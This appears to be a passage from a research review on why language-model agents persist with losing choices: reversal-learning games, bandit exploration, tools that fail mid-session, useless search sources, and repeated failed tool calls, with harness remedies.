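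The comparison between the fixed and random schedules has a related problem. Wang and colleagues report that random changes made all three models more persistent while also lowering their regret and raising their wins. They suggest that the models commit more firmly to a choice when the environment is unpredictable. On the fixed schedule, the better planet always differs from the last better planet. On the random schedule, planet E can be better, then tie with the other planet, then be better again. The chances of moving to the tie and of coming back are each one half, so about a quarter of the phases with a better planet involve no reversal. Staying with the same planet is correct in those phases, but the measure as defined counts it as perseveration.

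This could produce both the longer perseveration and the lower regret on the random schedule without any change in behaviour. If a model reacted to true reversals as before and made no mistakes in the remaining quarter of phases, its regret would fall by 25%. The actual drop was 21% for Gemini-3 and 20% for GPT-5.2. The longer perseveration is therefore weak evidence that unpredictability makes models rigid.

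DeepSeek's result on the fixed schedule is stranger. It won only 84 of the 250 trials. Tossing a coin would win 125, and always choosing the same planet would win between 100 and 115, because phases in which that planet is better end early. DeepSeek must have chosen the worse planet for most of the session, and staying with one planet can't by itself explain a score this low. It may have switched so late that the odds had already reversed again. Wang and colleagues don't examine this, and describe the problem as inertia.

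The human figures are also an imperfect comparison. They come from *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* (Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues, 2023), which used the same rule for ending a phase but paid online workers in the United States to choose between a circle and a square. Of the 154 people who completed a first session, 47 remained in the analysis. Most of the others didn't finish the second session five weeks later, and Schaaf and colleagues also excluded anyone who chose the better option less than 55% of the time. The model results weren't filtered this way, and most of DeepSeek's fixed-schedule sessions would have fallen below the 55% cutoff.

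### What a fitted learning model adds

To look for causes, Wang and colleagues fitted the kind of learner described earlier, with separate learning rates for wins ($\eta_+$) and losses ($\eta_-$). It keeps a value $Q$ for each planet, and after each trial the chosen planet's value moves toward 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The probability of choosing planet E is then

$$P(E) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(Q_E-Q_V)}},$$

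where $\beta$ measures *choice determinism*, or how reliably the player picks the option it currently values more. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and at high values even a small lead decides the matter.

Suppose the current planet has a value of 0.6, the other has a value of 0, and the player loses. With the learning rates for losses estimated on the fixed schedule, the current planet's value falls to 0.56 for DeepSeek ($\eta_- = 0.026$) and 0.18 for Gemini-3 ($\eta_- = 0.26$). With the human rate of 0.755, it falls to −0.61. Gemini-3's determinism is 7.4, so even a lead of 0.18 makes it repeat its choice about 80% of the time. With the human determinism of 1.3, the same lead would give 56%. Two players can therefore both repeat a losing choice, one because losses barely change its values and the other because it responds strongly to small differences in value.

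On the fixed schedule, DeepSeek's learning rate for wins was 0.42, sixteen times its rate for losses. By the balance formula given earlier for unequal learning rates, a player with these rates would come to estimate an 80% win rate for a planet that wins 20% of the time. It would then have little reason to leave the worse planet, however long it stayed.

An extended version of the model adds a parameter $\kappa$ for the planet the player did not choose. After each result, that planet's value moves in the opposite direction to the chosen planet's, by a fraction $\kappa$ of the usual step. Estimates of $\kappa$ were high for Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2, between 0.71 and 0.88. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a kind of confirmation bias, since every win also lowers the other planet's value and makes the player less likely to return to it.

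But after a loss, the same parameter has the opposite effect, because it raises the value of the alternative. *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour* describes updating both options as making a player *more* responsive to reversals, which makes sense when only one option can be better. The paper also gives a reason to distrust the estimates. When Schaaf and colleagues simulated players with known values of $\kappa$ in this same task and fitted the model to the simulated choices, the recovered values had almost no correlation with the true ones (at most 0.08). Averages over 200 sessions may be steadier than estimates for single players, but they are still weak evidence for a distinct cause of rigidity.

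Adding $\kappa$ also changes the other estimates. On the fixed schedule, Gemini-3 learns about equally from wins and losses in the simpler model (0.25 and 0.26), but much more from wins in the extended one (0.37 and 0.14). Only DeepSeek-V3.2 has a learning rate for losses that is near zero in both, so weak learning from losses describes it well but may not describe the other two LLMs.

This still only describes the behavior. Copying could produce the same numbers, since by the middle of a session the context holds a hundred or more lines, many of them naming the same planet. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of how models adapt to change without retraining, calls for studies of large models that compare different ways of keeping the history and expose failures caused by outdated context. Wang and colleagues always supplied the whole history. Cutting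 it to the last ten trials would show whether old successes were holding the models back. They also didn't try presenting the earlier choices as someone else's. That would test the claim by Schubert and colleagues that the asymmetry depends on having made the choice.

The wording of the feedback may also matter. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) found that models explore substantially more after negative rewards than after equivalent positive ones, possibly because of the reward scales common in their training text. The planet game reported each loss as −100, which should, if anything, have encouraged switching. A harness that reports failure as a low but positive score might encourage less switching.

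### Answering with and without reasoning

The models in the planet game could write only one letter. Wang and colleagues report their sampling settings but not whether Gemini-3 or GPT-5.2 reasoned silently before answering, which could make a large difference. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the other three 50%. The player tries buttons for up to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. When GPT-5 named a button after 15 rounds without extended reasoning, that button had on average a 52% probability of being the biased one, given what the model had seen. With extended reasoning, the average rose to 80%.

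Guiomar and colleagues tested eight models with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved the models' use of evidence much more than their choice of what to try next. It cut the loss in success rate from poor final answers by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from poor sampling by only 3.0. Every model sampled less well than people did. The task had no reversals, so it is a guess that these results carry over to them. If they do, a reasoning model should get better at noticing that its option has gone bad, but may still be reluctant to test the alternative.

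An older benchmark, *Reflection-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), shows that reasoning can also hurt. It tested 16 models, most from 2024, on a two-option task whose 80/20 odds reversed once, after trial 20. Most of the 44 combinations of model and prompt followed a win-stay, lose-shift pattern, but the five that scored below 50 were rigid and did not adapt. o1-mini, a reasoning model, scored below 50 with both prompts it received. DeepSeek-V3 scored 48.9 when told to think step by step and 70.6 when told to answer directly.

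Li and colleagues scored each model by comparing a moving average of its choices with the true odds, so a player scores highest by choosing the better option 80% of the time. A player that always chose it would win more but score lower. Random play averaged about 56, with one random player in twenty scoring 68 or more, and most combinations were run only twice. DeepSeek-V3's sharp drop in score under step-by-step prompting is therefore suggestive at best.

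In one test from the same benchmark, one option always wins and the other always loses, and they swap every two trials. A player who switches only after losing will lose once per swap, which can be avoided by learning the pattern and switching beforehand. No model learned the pattern in 20 swaps, and most kept reacting to each loss. This resembles the group-guessing game, where the models also responded to every failure without improving from one game to the next.

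Results are mixed on card sorting, a related test in which the player must discover a hidden sorting rule that later changes. In *Reflection-Bench*, average accuracy fell from 80% under the first rule to 44% under the second and 26% under the third, and models fell back on sorting by shape. By contrast, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that its two best models performed accurately and consistently on a version with unannounced changes. Training a model on human decisions doesn't guarantee flexibility. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, sometimes kept making the same choice after the odds reversed.

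### Knowing the right choice and taking another

The planet game can't show whether a model failed to work out that the odds had changed or worked it out and stayed anyway. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* separates these two kinds of failure by making the model write down its calculation. It tested Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on a *bandit*, a game in which the player repeatedly picks from several options with unknown payoffs. The odds never changed, but a model could still settle on a mediocre option and leave better ones untried.

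The 27-billion-parameter model had to apply a standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound), which gives each option $a$ a score:

$$\text{score}(a) = \text{average payoff of } a + C\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(a)}},$$

where $t$ is the number of trials so far, $N(a)$ the number of times the player has tried $a$, and $C$ a constant. The second term is a bonus for options with little data, so the highest score often belongs to one the player has neglected. The model wrote out the method, computed the scores and chose.

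The model's calculation identified the right option 87% of the time. In those cases, the model took that option only 21% of the time and made the *greedy* choice, the best-scoring option among those it had already tried, 58% of the time (64% in the paper's introduction). The model had just written down the better option, so ignorance of it can't explain this. But the models tested were small ones from 2024, and the paper leaves larger ones to future work.

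The study also tested copying by prefilling histories in which one action appeared up to 100 times in a row. The smallest model chose the most frequent action in 96% of cases, even when its reward was low. The largest did so in only 14%, and became less certain as the repetitions increased. Repetition can therefore keep a small model on a losing option even if it has learned nothing about the options' value. The largest model explored too little. With ten options and 50 trials, it never tried about a third of them.

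The simplest and most effective remedy for this was to have the harness make the model try every option once at the start. The 27-billion-parameter model then almost matched UCB, without any training. It could use information about the alternatives but didn't gather it on its own.

### Training agents to explore

The researchers also trained the two smaller models on their own written reasoning, using reinforcement learning to favor reasoning that led to higher payoffs. In the 2-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of options tried by 12 percentage points. When an action had appeared no more than ten times in a row, the model's tendency to copy it fell from 70% to 35%, but the tendency remained high after many repetitions. A one-point bonus for trying each new option raised the share tried from 50% to 70%. When trained without written reasoning, the model barely reached the level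 it had achieved with reasoning before training.

The same training worked on tic-tac-toe. Against an opponent that moved at random, the small model's average return rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a strong search program, it rose from −0.95 to 0, which means the trained model typically drew. Since the return can be negative, a loss evidently counts as a negative score. The return is therefore better understood as wins minus losses, as a share of games, although the paper equates 0.15 with winning 15% of games. Good results also required the harness to list the legal moves.

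However, an agent can score higher on average and still have a new weakness. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on bandits, some by reinforcement learning and some by imitating UCB. The trained models performed about as well as the standard algorithms, even in games six times longer than those in training. But they were more likely than untrained models to abandon the best option after a few poor early results and never return to it. Models rewarded for matching UCB's choices often beat it on average by exploring less than it did, which is a poor strategy for an agent that may need to go back to an option it has given up.

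Part of the trouble is how ordinary training gives credit. An attempt that fails but reveals something useful earns nothing. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, changed this by training a model on several attempts at the same task in sequence. After each failure the model writes a reflection, which stays in its context for the next attempt. The credit for attempt $n$ includes what later attempts earn:

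$$G^{(n)} = g^{(n)} + \sum_{m>n} \gamma^{\,m-n} g^{(m)}.$$

Here $g^{(m)}$ is the return of attempt $m$ alone. With the default $\gamma = 0.6$, a success on the third attempt adds 36% of its value to the first, so it can be worthwhile to use an early attempt to gather information.

Jiang and colleagues report that, with Qwen3-4B, their method beat ordinary reinforcement learning's success rate by 11 percentage points on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site. Ordinary training made one model much better at Minesweeper, but the model gained little from retrying after a loss. It solved 48.8% of boards in one attempt and only 51.6% when allowed three.

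*ECHO* (2026) assigns credit turn by turn, and *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) studies how training on the environment's responses changes exploration. But in the bandit and multi-attempt experiments described here, the rules stay the same throughout a task, so an agent can do well by exploring early and then committing. That habit works poorly when the odds reverse. Adding unannounced reversals to the training games would test whether agents can learn when to start exploring again.

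## Tools that stop working during a session

Agents often have several tools that do the same job, and the one they have been using can stop working without notice. Ye adapted the Wisconsin card-sorting test to this situation. The adapted test is close to reversal learning, except that the options are tools.

The agent acts as a scheduling assistant. On each turn, a user asks it to arrange a meeting, and it has to find a free slot and draft an email. It has three groups of five tools for finding slots. All fifteen tools take the same inputs and differ only in their names and descriptions, but only one group works at any time. Calls to the other two groups return only a failure notice.

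Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye then splits the session into three copies with the same history. A works again in the first copy, C works for the first time in the second, and B keeps working in the third, which is the control. The first two copies split again in the same way after turn 65 and run to turn 90. Each model went through this 16 times with its whole history in the context, and used a medium amount of reasoning where the provider allowed it.

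### How the score works

The main score, which Ye calls set-shifting accuracy, is

$$\Phi = \prod_{k=1}^{K} s_k,$$

where $s_k$ is the share of slot-finding calls that go to the working group in the $k$-th phase after turn 15. Ye also measures task completion. A turn counts as complete if the agent calls at least one tool from the working group, makes the other calls the request needs (checking time zones, for example) and does nothing forbidden, such as sending the email without permission.

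The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose the working group changes from A to B to C, with 25 turns in each of the last two phases, and compare three invented agents that handle everything else correctly:

| Agent | Share in each phase | Score | Tasks completed after turn 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls all three groups once on every turn | 1/3 | 0.11 | 100% |
| Calls only A, once per turn | 0 | 0 | 0% |
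| Tries all three on the first turn after a change, then calls only the one that works | 25/27 | 0.86 | 100% |

The first agent scores almost as badly as the second, but it completes every task. It wastes calls, which matters if they are slow or expensive. The third agent's 0.86 is a useful benchmark, since an agent that has to discover each change for itself can't do much better.

### Settling on one group or calling several

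The table gives the results for the first split. The scores cover turns 16 to 65, and the last two columns cover the phase when C works.

| Model | Score, B keeps working | Score, A works again | Score, C works | Turns without a call to C | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 13% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 34% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 39% | 60% |
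| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 57% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 scored only 0.28 in the control, where it had no change to notice at turn 41, so most of its low score comes from calling extra groups. Once C became the working group, GPT-5.5 called all three groups on 51% of turns and rarely left C out. Ye calls this pattern *retention*. Claude Opus 4.8 did much the same in a smaller test of six runs and completed 99% of tasks in the C phase.

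DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows the other pattern, *concentration*, in which an agent settles on one group and misses the change. It scored 0.82 when B kept working and about half that when the working group changed. In 12 of its 16 runs, it was making at least 80% of its calls to B by turn 40. Whenever one of those runs later left out C, it went back to B. Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite had settled on B in 10 runs and went back to it 93% of the time. Both models perseverated in the strict sense, because they had settled on B while it worked.

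MiMo-V2.5 had settled on B in only two runs, and mostly used a mixture of A and B. In one session, it responded to the change at turn 41 by making eight slot-finding calls instead of its usual three, all to A and B. Its reasoning suggests that it never tried C because it took the result "false" to mean that there were no free slots that morning, rather than that a tool was broken. It then drafted an email asking for alternative days.

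In one DeepSeek session, the agent used A throughout. At turn 41 it called two A tools, wrote "All failed", took a time from the time-zone tool's output and drafted the email. It did the same for the rest of the phase. The agent never saw its test results, so the failing tools may have looked to it like a minor problem with an easy workaround.

A clearer error message did not solve the problem. Ye reran one sequence of changes with a notice that the tool was temporarily unavailable. GPT-5.5 called all three groups less often, but its score barely changed (0.06 before, 0.05 after). DeepSeek's score also barely changed (0.36 before, 0.34 after). Each model had only four or five runs with the new message. Ye didn't test it on MiMo, the model whose reasoning suggests it most needed a clearer message.

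It is less clear whether the length of the session matters. Ye concludes that it adds little, because the share of calls to the working group was similar after the second and third changes. But when C first worked at turn 66 instead of turn 41, completion was lower for GPT-5.5 (69% instead of 87%), DeepSeek (44% instead of 66%) and Gemini (23% instead of 39%), and higher only for MiMo (68% instead of 60%). By turn 66, an agent that had been trying C had seen it fail for another 25 turns, so it could have reasonably inferred that C wouldn't work. A longer context or a stronger habit could also have contributed to leaving C out.

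### An instruction to reuse what last worked

Ye also tested adding an instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation. The added instruction told the agent to reuse the tool that had most recently succeeded and to switch to another group as soon as that tool failed. Each model ran eight times with this instruction. The scores below are averages over all branches.

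| Model | Score without | Score with | Turns that missed C, without | Turns that missed C, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |

GPT-5.5 gained the most, but its gain is less interesting because the instruction also told the agent not to mix groups in the same turn, and mixing was the main reason for GPT-5.5's low score. That clause alone could have produced most of the rise. GPT-5.5's tendency to call every group also depended on how the tools were described. In a test with five groups of cloud-storage tools, it called all five when they were described as parts of one service, and about one per turn when they were described as rival providers. The one-service descriptions said that the agent needed every group to get the whole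 picture, so calling them all was the obvious thing to do.

DeepSeek's gain is better evidence about ability. In one session with the instruction, it had been calling only B when C became the working group. It tried B, then A, then C within one turn, and used only C after that. So it could recognise a failure, look for an alternative and commit to what it found. Without the instruction, it often did none of this, which could be because it didn't decide to switch, but not because it was unable to learn from failures in its context. However, the instruction did more than prompt DeepSeek to switch. It also implied that tools fail in groups, which the agent might not have worked out, and that a single failure is reason enough to leave.

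MiMo and Gemini may have been unable to keep track of which group last worked, or they may have kept track and ignored the instruction. Asking them to name that group before each call would help to tell these explanations apart. Ye suggests that such models may need training instead of prompting. *Bench2Robust* (2026) has an example of what training might change. After one malformed response, an untrained model handed a customer over to a human without trying to look them up by email. A version trained with reinforcement learning got round a different tool error by finding the information it needed another way. The two runs had different faults, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of training.

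The instruction is also particularly suited to this test, because Ye's tools either always work or always fail, which makes one failure conclusive. In the planet game, even the better option lost 20% of the time, so an agent that followed the same rule would have switched too often. Ye proposes testing unreliable tools as a next step.

### An error message that recommends another tool

Ye's agents had to infer that another group might work. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that were told to try an alternative. The benchmark has 830 database questions and 4,450 functions with uninformative names such as "function_987", which the agent finds through a search tool. Every question has at least two solutions that use different functions. When the agent first calls a function that belongs to a solution, the harness disables that function and reports that it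 is "currently unavailable", adding "Please try a different function."

| Model | Correct, no outage | Correct, first function disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64% | 35% |

In 53% to 66% of the failed runs, the function the agent needed never appeared in its search results. Most of the failures therefore don't show a refusal to change course, although the results look like one. In another 12% to 26% of failed runs, the function appeared and the agent didn't use it. These figures include questions that the models would have got wrong anyway. Gemini failed 489 questions with the outage, and its accuracy without one implies that it would have failed about 237 without it.

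Finding a second solution is also harder than finding a first, so even an agent that reacts perfectly to the message is likely to lose some accuracy. Wang, Hager and colleagues tested how much the search contributes to this loss by putting the functions directly in the prompt. When the prompt contained only the three functions relevant to the question, the outage reduced Qwen 2.5's accuracy only slightly. With 81 functions in the prompt, its accuracy after an outage fell below 40%. The model could evidently follow the advice to try something else when it had few functions to choose from.

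When no correct function was available, Llama 3.3 often stopped before it ran out of turns, while Qwen 2.5 generally kept going. None of the models tested is recent, and the main results include no reasoning models.

Newer models still struggle with faulty tools. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 1,106 tasks in which tools broke, changed their output format or contradicted one another, always with some way to recover. The best model solved 51% and GPT-5.4 solved 45%. Tian and colleagues blame poor diagnosis of the fault, partly because targeted hints rescued many failed tasks. But a hint about how to recover can supply both the diagnosis and the decision to switch, so this doesn't show which was missing. In tests of 13 open models, Woo and colleagues found that the same error feedback could lead to different next actions depending on where in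 the conversation it appeared.

### Judging a source useless and querying it again

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured whether agents judge a tool useless separately from whether they keep using it. The agents answer questions that require two facts, using a collection of ten paragraphs and at most eight actions. When the search tool fails, it returns a paragraph from an unrelated question, and the agent can keep searching or give an answer. The tool fails permanently in some conditions and recovers after one to three failures in others, so stopping at the first bad result can also be a mistake.

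After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model, in the copy, whether the result had been useful. The agent never saw this exchange. The models called a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time, but most of them kept querying it. After five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292 questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1 of 284. When the harness made Haiku answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right.

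An agent might see that the results are useless and still expect the next search to help. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked three of the smaller models to estimate their chances if they continued and if they answered immediately. The estimates were wrong in different directions, and the models didn't act on them. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its estimates favoured answering.

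It is harder to measure whether an agent stops *because of* the useless results, since the number of failures grows with the number of steps. An agent that always stops at the sixth action would seem to be responding to five failures. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared decisions made at the same step. In one group of histories, every result so far was useless, and in the other, an earlier result had been useful. An agent that counts failures should stop more often in the first group, but the four open models stopped less often there, by 2 to 11 percentage points.

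Most changes to the prompt affected when the models answered but didn't fix the problem. When the three smaller models were told they had eight actions, most of their answers on a failing source came on the last one. With sixteen actions, they typically waited until the sixteenth. A written rule to answer after five useless results in a row had at most a partial effect. Showing the smaller models a running count of useless results didn't lead them to use it to decide when to stop. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B answered on 97% of failing-source questions instead of 11%, but when the source recovered after two failures, it answered too early, before seeing any real result, 47% of the time.

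The rule worked when the harness applied it. After the agent had judged five results in a row useless, the harness removed every action except answering.

| Model | Permanently failing source, alone | With enforced rule | Average of six conditions, alone | With enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 38% | 50% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 51% | 63% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
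| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 15% | 45% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 14% | 26% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 10% | 19% | 24% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that partly stopped in response to the evidence without help. It ran on only 100 questions, and its average gain was not statistically significant. The rule worked about as well when a crude check for words shared by the question and the result replaced the agent's own judgment.

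This is strong evidence for a gap between judging and acting, but persisting is less irrational here than it looks. An agent could stop only by answering from memory, and the original prompt didn't say that this was allowed or that an unanswered question would count as wrong. When the three smaller models answered after five useless results, they were right only 15% to 17% of the time. Answers that unreliable still earn points on a benchmark, but a user might prefer no answer. But telling the models they could answer from memory had little effect on two of these three, so reluctance to guess can't be the whole explanation.

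Some models did switch tools when they had a better option. Zhang and colleagues added a slower backup search and suggested that the models use it when the main search wasn't helping. Qwen3-32B had switched by the fourth action on 95% of questions and Qwen3-8B on 73%, usually after the first useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17%. It got 5% of questions right, compared with 50% when the main search worked. Disabling the main search after five useless results raised its accuracy from 5% to 22%.

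*From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) attributes the problem to poor judgment instead, saying that agents rationalise their earlier actions and so fail to reject irrelevant search results. In its test with GPT-4o and 50 queries, a filter outside the agent's context did better than one inside it. The two accounts may apply to different kinds of failure, because an unrelated paragraph is easy to dismiss. When Zhang and colleagues used pages on the right topic with the key facts removed, the models recognised them as useless only 76% to 97% of the time, and usually kept searching even after five such judgments.

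For Claude Haiku 4.5, a simpler remedy did even better on average than the enforced rule. Telling the model that each search would deduct 0.05 points and a correct answer would earn one point raised its success rate to 66%, compared with 61% under the rule on the same questions. The model answered almost every question, but it didn't base its decision to stop searching on the evidence. The comparison slightly favours the deduction, because only those runs let the model correct a badly formatted action.

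The enforced rule can also make an agent give up too early. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold of five to suit sources that recover after at most three failures. When the source recovered after exactly five failures, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 41% to 20% and Qwen3-32B's from 43% to 29%.

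## Repeating a tool call that has just failed

Some agents send exactly the same tool call again after reading that it failed. Many people who build agents expect the error message to prevent this. Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, advises developers to leave failed actions and their errors in the context. According to *Manus Context Engineering*, a summary of that advice, a model that sees a failed action becomes less likely to try similar ones.

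In August 2026, Gumaan tested this assumption on six small models and found the opposite. Recording a failed call with its error message made the models more likely to write the same call again. Gumaan's follow-up in October found that the effect reverses, at least in games, for mistakes the model was already likely to make.

### Corrective gain

At a point in a task where the model has to choose its next call, Gumaan broke the correct call in a known way, for example by misspelling an argument's name. The context then presented the broken call as the model's own, followed by the error it produces. Every model could therefore face exactly the same failures, and Gumaan didn't have to wait for the models to make mistakes.

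*Corrective gain* is the log-probability of the failed call before the failure is in the context, minus its log-probability afterwards. If $a$ is the failed call, $C$ the context before it, and $C_{\text{error}}$ the context with the call and its error message added, then

$$G = \log P(a\mid C) - \log P(a\mid C_{\text{error}}).$$

A positive gain means that the record discourages the call, as the harness intends. A negative gain means that it encourages repetition.

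A model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the log-probability of a call is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, and adding one nat multiplies a probability by $e \approx 2.72$. The average gain for tool calls was −1.03 nats per token, so each token of the failed call became $e^{1.03} \approx 2.8$ times as probable. This is a change in probability, although Gumaan calls it a change in the odds. A token that had a 20% chance would now have a 56% chance, which multiplies its odds by about five.

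To separate copying from the effect of the error message, Gumaan also measured the probability with a neutral acknowledgement ("Call recorded.") in place of the error. Call that context $C_{\text{neutral}}$. The push toward repetition is then

$$-G = \underbrace{\log P(a\mid C_{\text{neutral}}) - \log P(a\mid C)}_{\text{copying}} + \underbrace{\log P(a\mid C_{\text{error}}) - \log P(a\mid C_{\text{neutral}})}_{\text{meaning of the message}}.$$

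For SmolLM2-135M, the smallest model, copying contributed 21.69 nats toward repetition and the meaning of the message contributed 2.23, for a total of 23.92. The contribution from meaning should have been negative, since the message reports a failure. Gumaan suggests that it was positive because explaining the error usually means naming the tool and the argument again.

Raising the whole call's log-probability by 23.92 nats makes it about 24 billion times as probable, which is possible only because the call was initially extremely improbable.

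*Induction heads* are a likely mechanism for the copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes them as components of a language model that detect earlier occurrences of the current text and make whatever followed it then more likely to come next. So once a model has written the first few tokens of a failed call, the earlier call makes each remaining token more likely. When the record showed the same call failing twice instead of once, another repeat became 3.33 nats more likely, and after three failures the increase was 4.03 nats. Gumaan didn't examine the models' internal components, so the link to induction heads is an inference from behaviour.

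### Results for office tools and program repair

Gumaan built a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars, messages and unit conversion. Each task takes two to four tool calls. In a typical failure, the model looks up a contact using the argument "contact_name" when the tool requires "name".

In the table, "Chance of repeating" is the failed call's share of the probability among four candidates: the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. "Exact repeats" is the share of cases in which the model would write the whole failed call again if it always picked its most likely next token (*greedy decoding*).

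| Model | Copying (nats) | Message (nats) | Total push (nats) | Chance of repeating, before | After | Exact repeats, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 21.69 | 2.23 | 23.92 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 16.08 | 2.54 | 18.62 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 9.91 | 4.00 | 13.91 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 18.25 | 2.78 | 21.50 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.42 | 3.26 | 12.41 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
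| SmolLM2-1.7B | 11.67 | 2.24 | 13.91 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |

(For Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, the two parts don't quite add up to the total, probably because the averages cover slightly different sets of calls.)

On average, the chance of repeating the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54, and exact repeats rose from 0% to 19%. Copying accounted for about 83% of the increase in log-probability. But almost all the exact repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models. Qwen3-0.6B had the second-largest increase but no exact repeats, because it was so unlikely to make the failed calls to begin with. A large change in log-probability is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent will get stuck repeating a call.

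The correct call also became more likely, by 4.30 nats on average, because it shares most of its text with the failed one. But the failed call gained much more, so the record still raised its probability relative to that of the correct call.

The second environment used short Python programming problems. Gumaan made one small change to a working solution, such as reversing a comparison, and returned the real output of the Python interpreter. He tested three models, and the push toward repetition was again about one nat per token. This time the error message slightly discouraged repetition, but the effect of copying was about 61 times as large.

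In the office environment, Gumaan tried wording the error as a bare category name and as a long message that named the argument the model should have used. Neither measurably changed the probability of a repeat, but quoting the failed call in the message made a repeat 0.71 nats more likely. These comparisons used only SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, which may be too small to make good use of a detailed hint.

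In another control, the context showed a different wrong call failing. The original wrong call was then 13.71 nats less likely than when the context showed the original call failing. This counts against the persona explanation here, because both contexts show an agent making a mistake, but only one contains the exact text to copy.

Gumaan reports that the effect weakens within each family as models get larger, but SmolLM2 is the only family with more than one size. Its total push falls with size, from 23.92 to 18.62 to 13.91 nats, while the contribution of the message hardly changes. The larger SmolLM2 models copied less but didn't make better use of the error.

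The six models have between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models in most current agents. A line fitted through the six results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time puts that point between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan reports these figures to warn against extrapolating.

### Four remedies

Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B make its own tool calls on 24 office tasks, with greedy decoding and at most six steps per task. A failed action counts as a repeat if it exactly matches an earlier failed action in the same run. A run counts as ending in a loop if it reaches the step limit after repeating an action.

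| Harness | Tasks solved | Failed actions that were repeats | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard record | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| "Do not repeat" instruction | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Description replaces the call | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Standard record, failed calls blocked | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Description, failed calls blocked | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Failed attempt deleted | 33% | 80% | 67% |

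The instruction told the model not to repeat a failed call and to change it before trying again. The probability of a repeat stayed essentially unchanged because the text to copy was still in the context, and the drop in repeats in the table is too uncertain to count as an effect. Yet with the instruction, the model solved 14 tasks instead of 10 and used fewer tokens. Gumaan declines to explain this and suggests only that the instruction may have made the model more careful or less willing to give up early. Ye's instruction, which helped GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek with failing tools, instead told the agent which tool to use next.

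Replacing the failed call with a description removes the text the model could copy but keeps the reason the call failed. For example, the harness writes that the first attempt to find a contact failed because of an unrecognised argument name. Across the six models, this removed 76% of the push toward repetition. Simply noting that the attempt had failed worked at least as well on the two models tested, so the benefit came from leaving out the call, not from the explanation.

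The description is easy to produce, since the harness already knows which error occurred. But editing old entries can be expensive. Manus' *Context Engineering for AI Agents* advises developers not to modify earlier actions, because any change stops the model from reusing its stored processing of the text that follows. At the Claude Sonnet prices it lists, fresh input costs ten times as much as stored input. A harness can avoid most of this cost by writing the description as soon as the call fails, before any later text depends on it.

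The third remedy blocks the failed text during generation. When the model has repeated all of a failed call except the last token, the harness sets that token's probability to zero. Blocking the first token would also rule out the corrected call, which often starts the same way. Blocking the last token cut repeats from 31% to 8% but didn't help the model solve more tasks. In one task, the model had sent the same faulty file-writing call five times. With the block in place, it added pieces of the error message to the call as an extra argument. The harness counted the altered calls as new, although they contained the same mistake.

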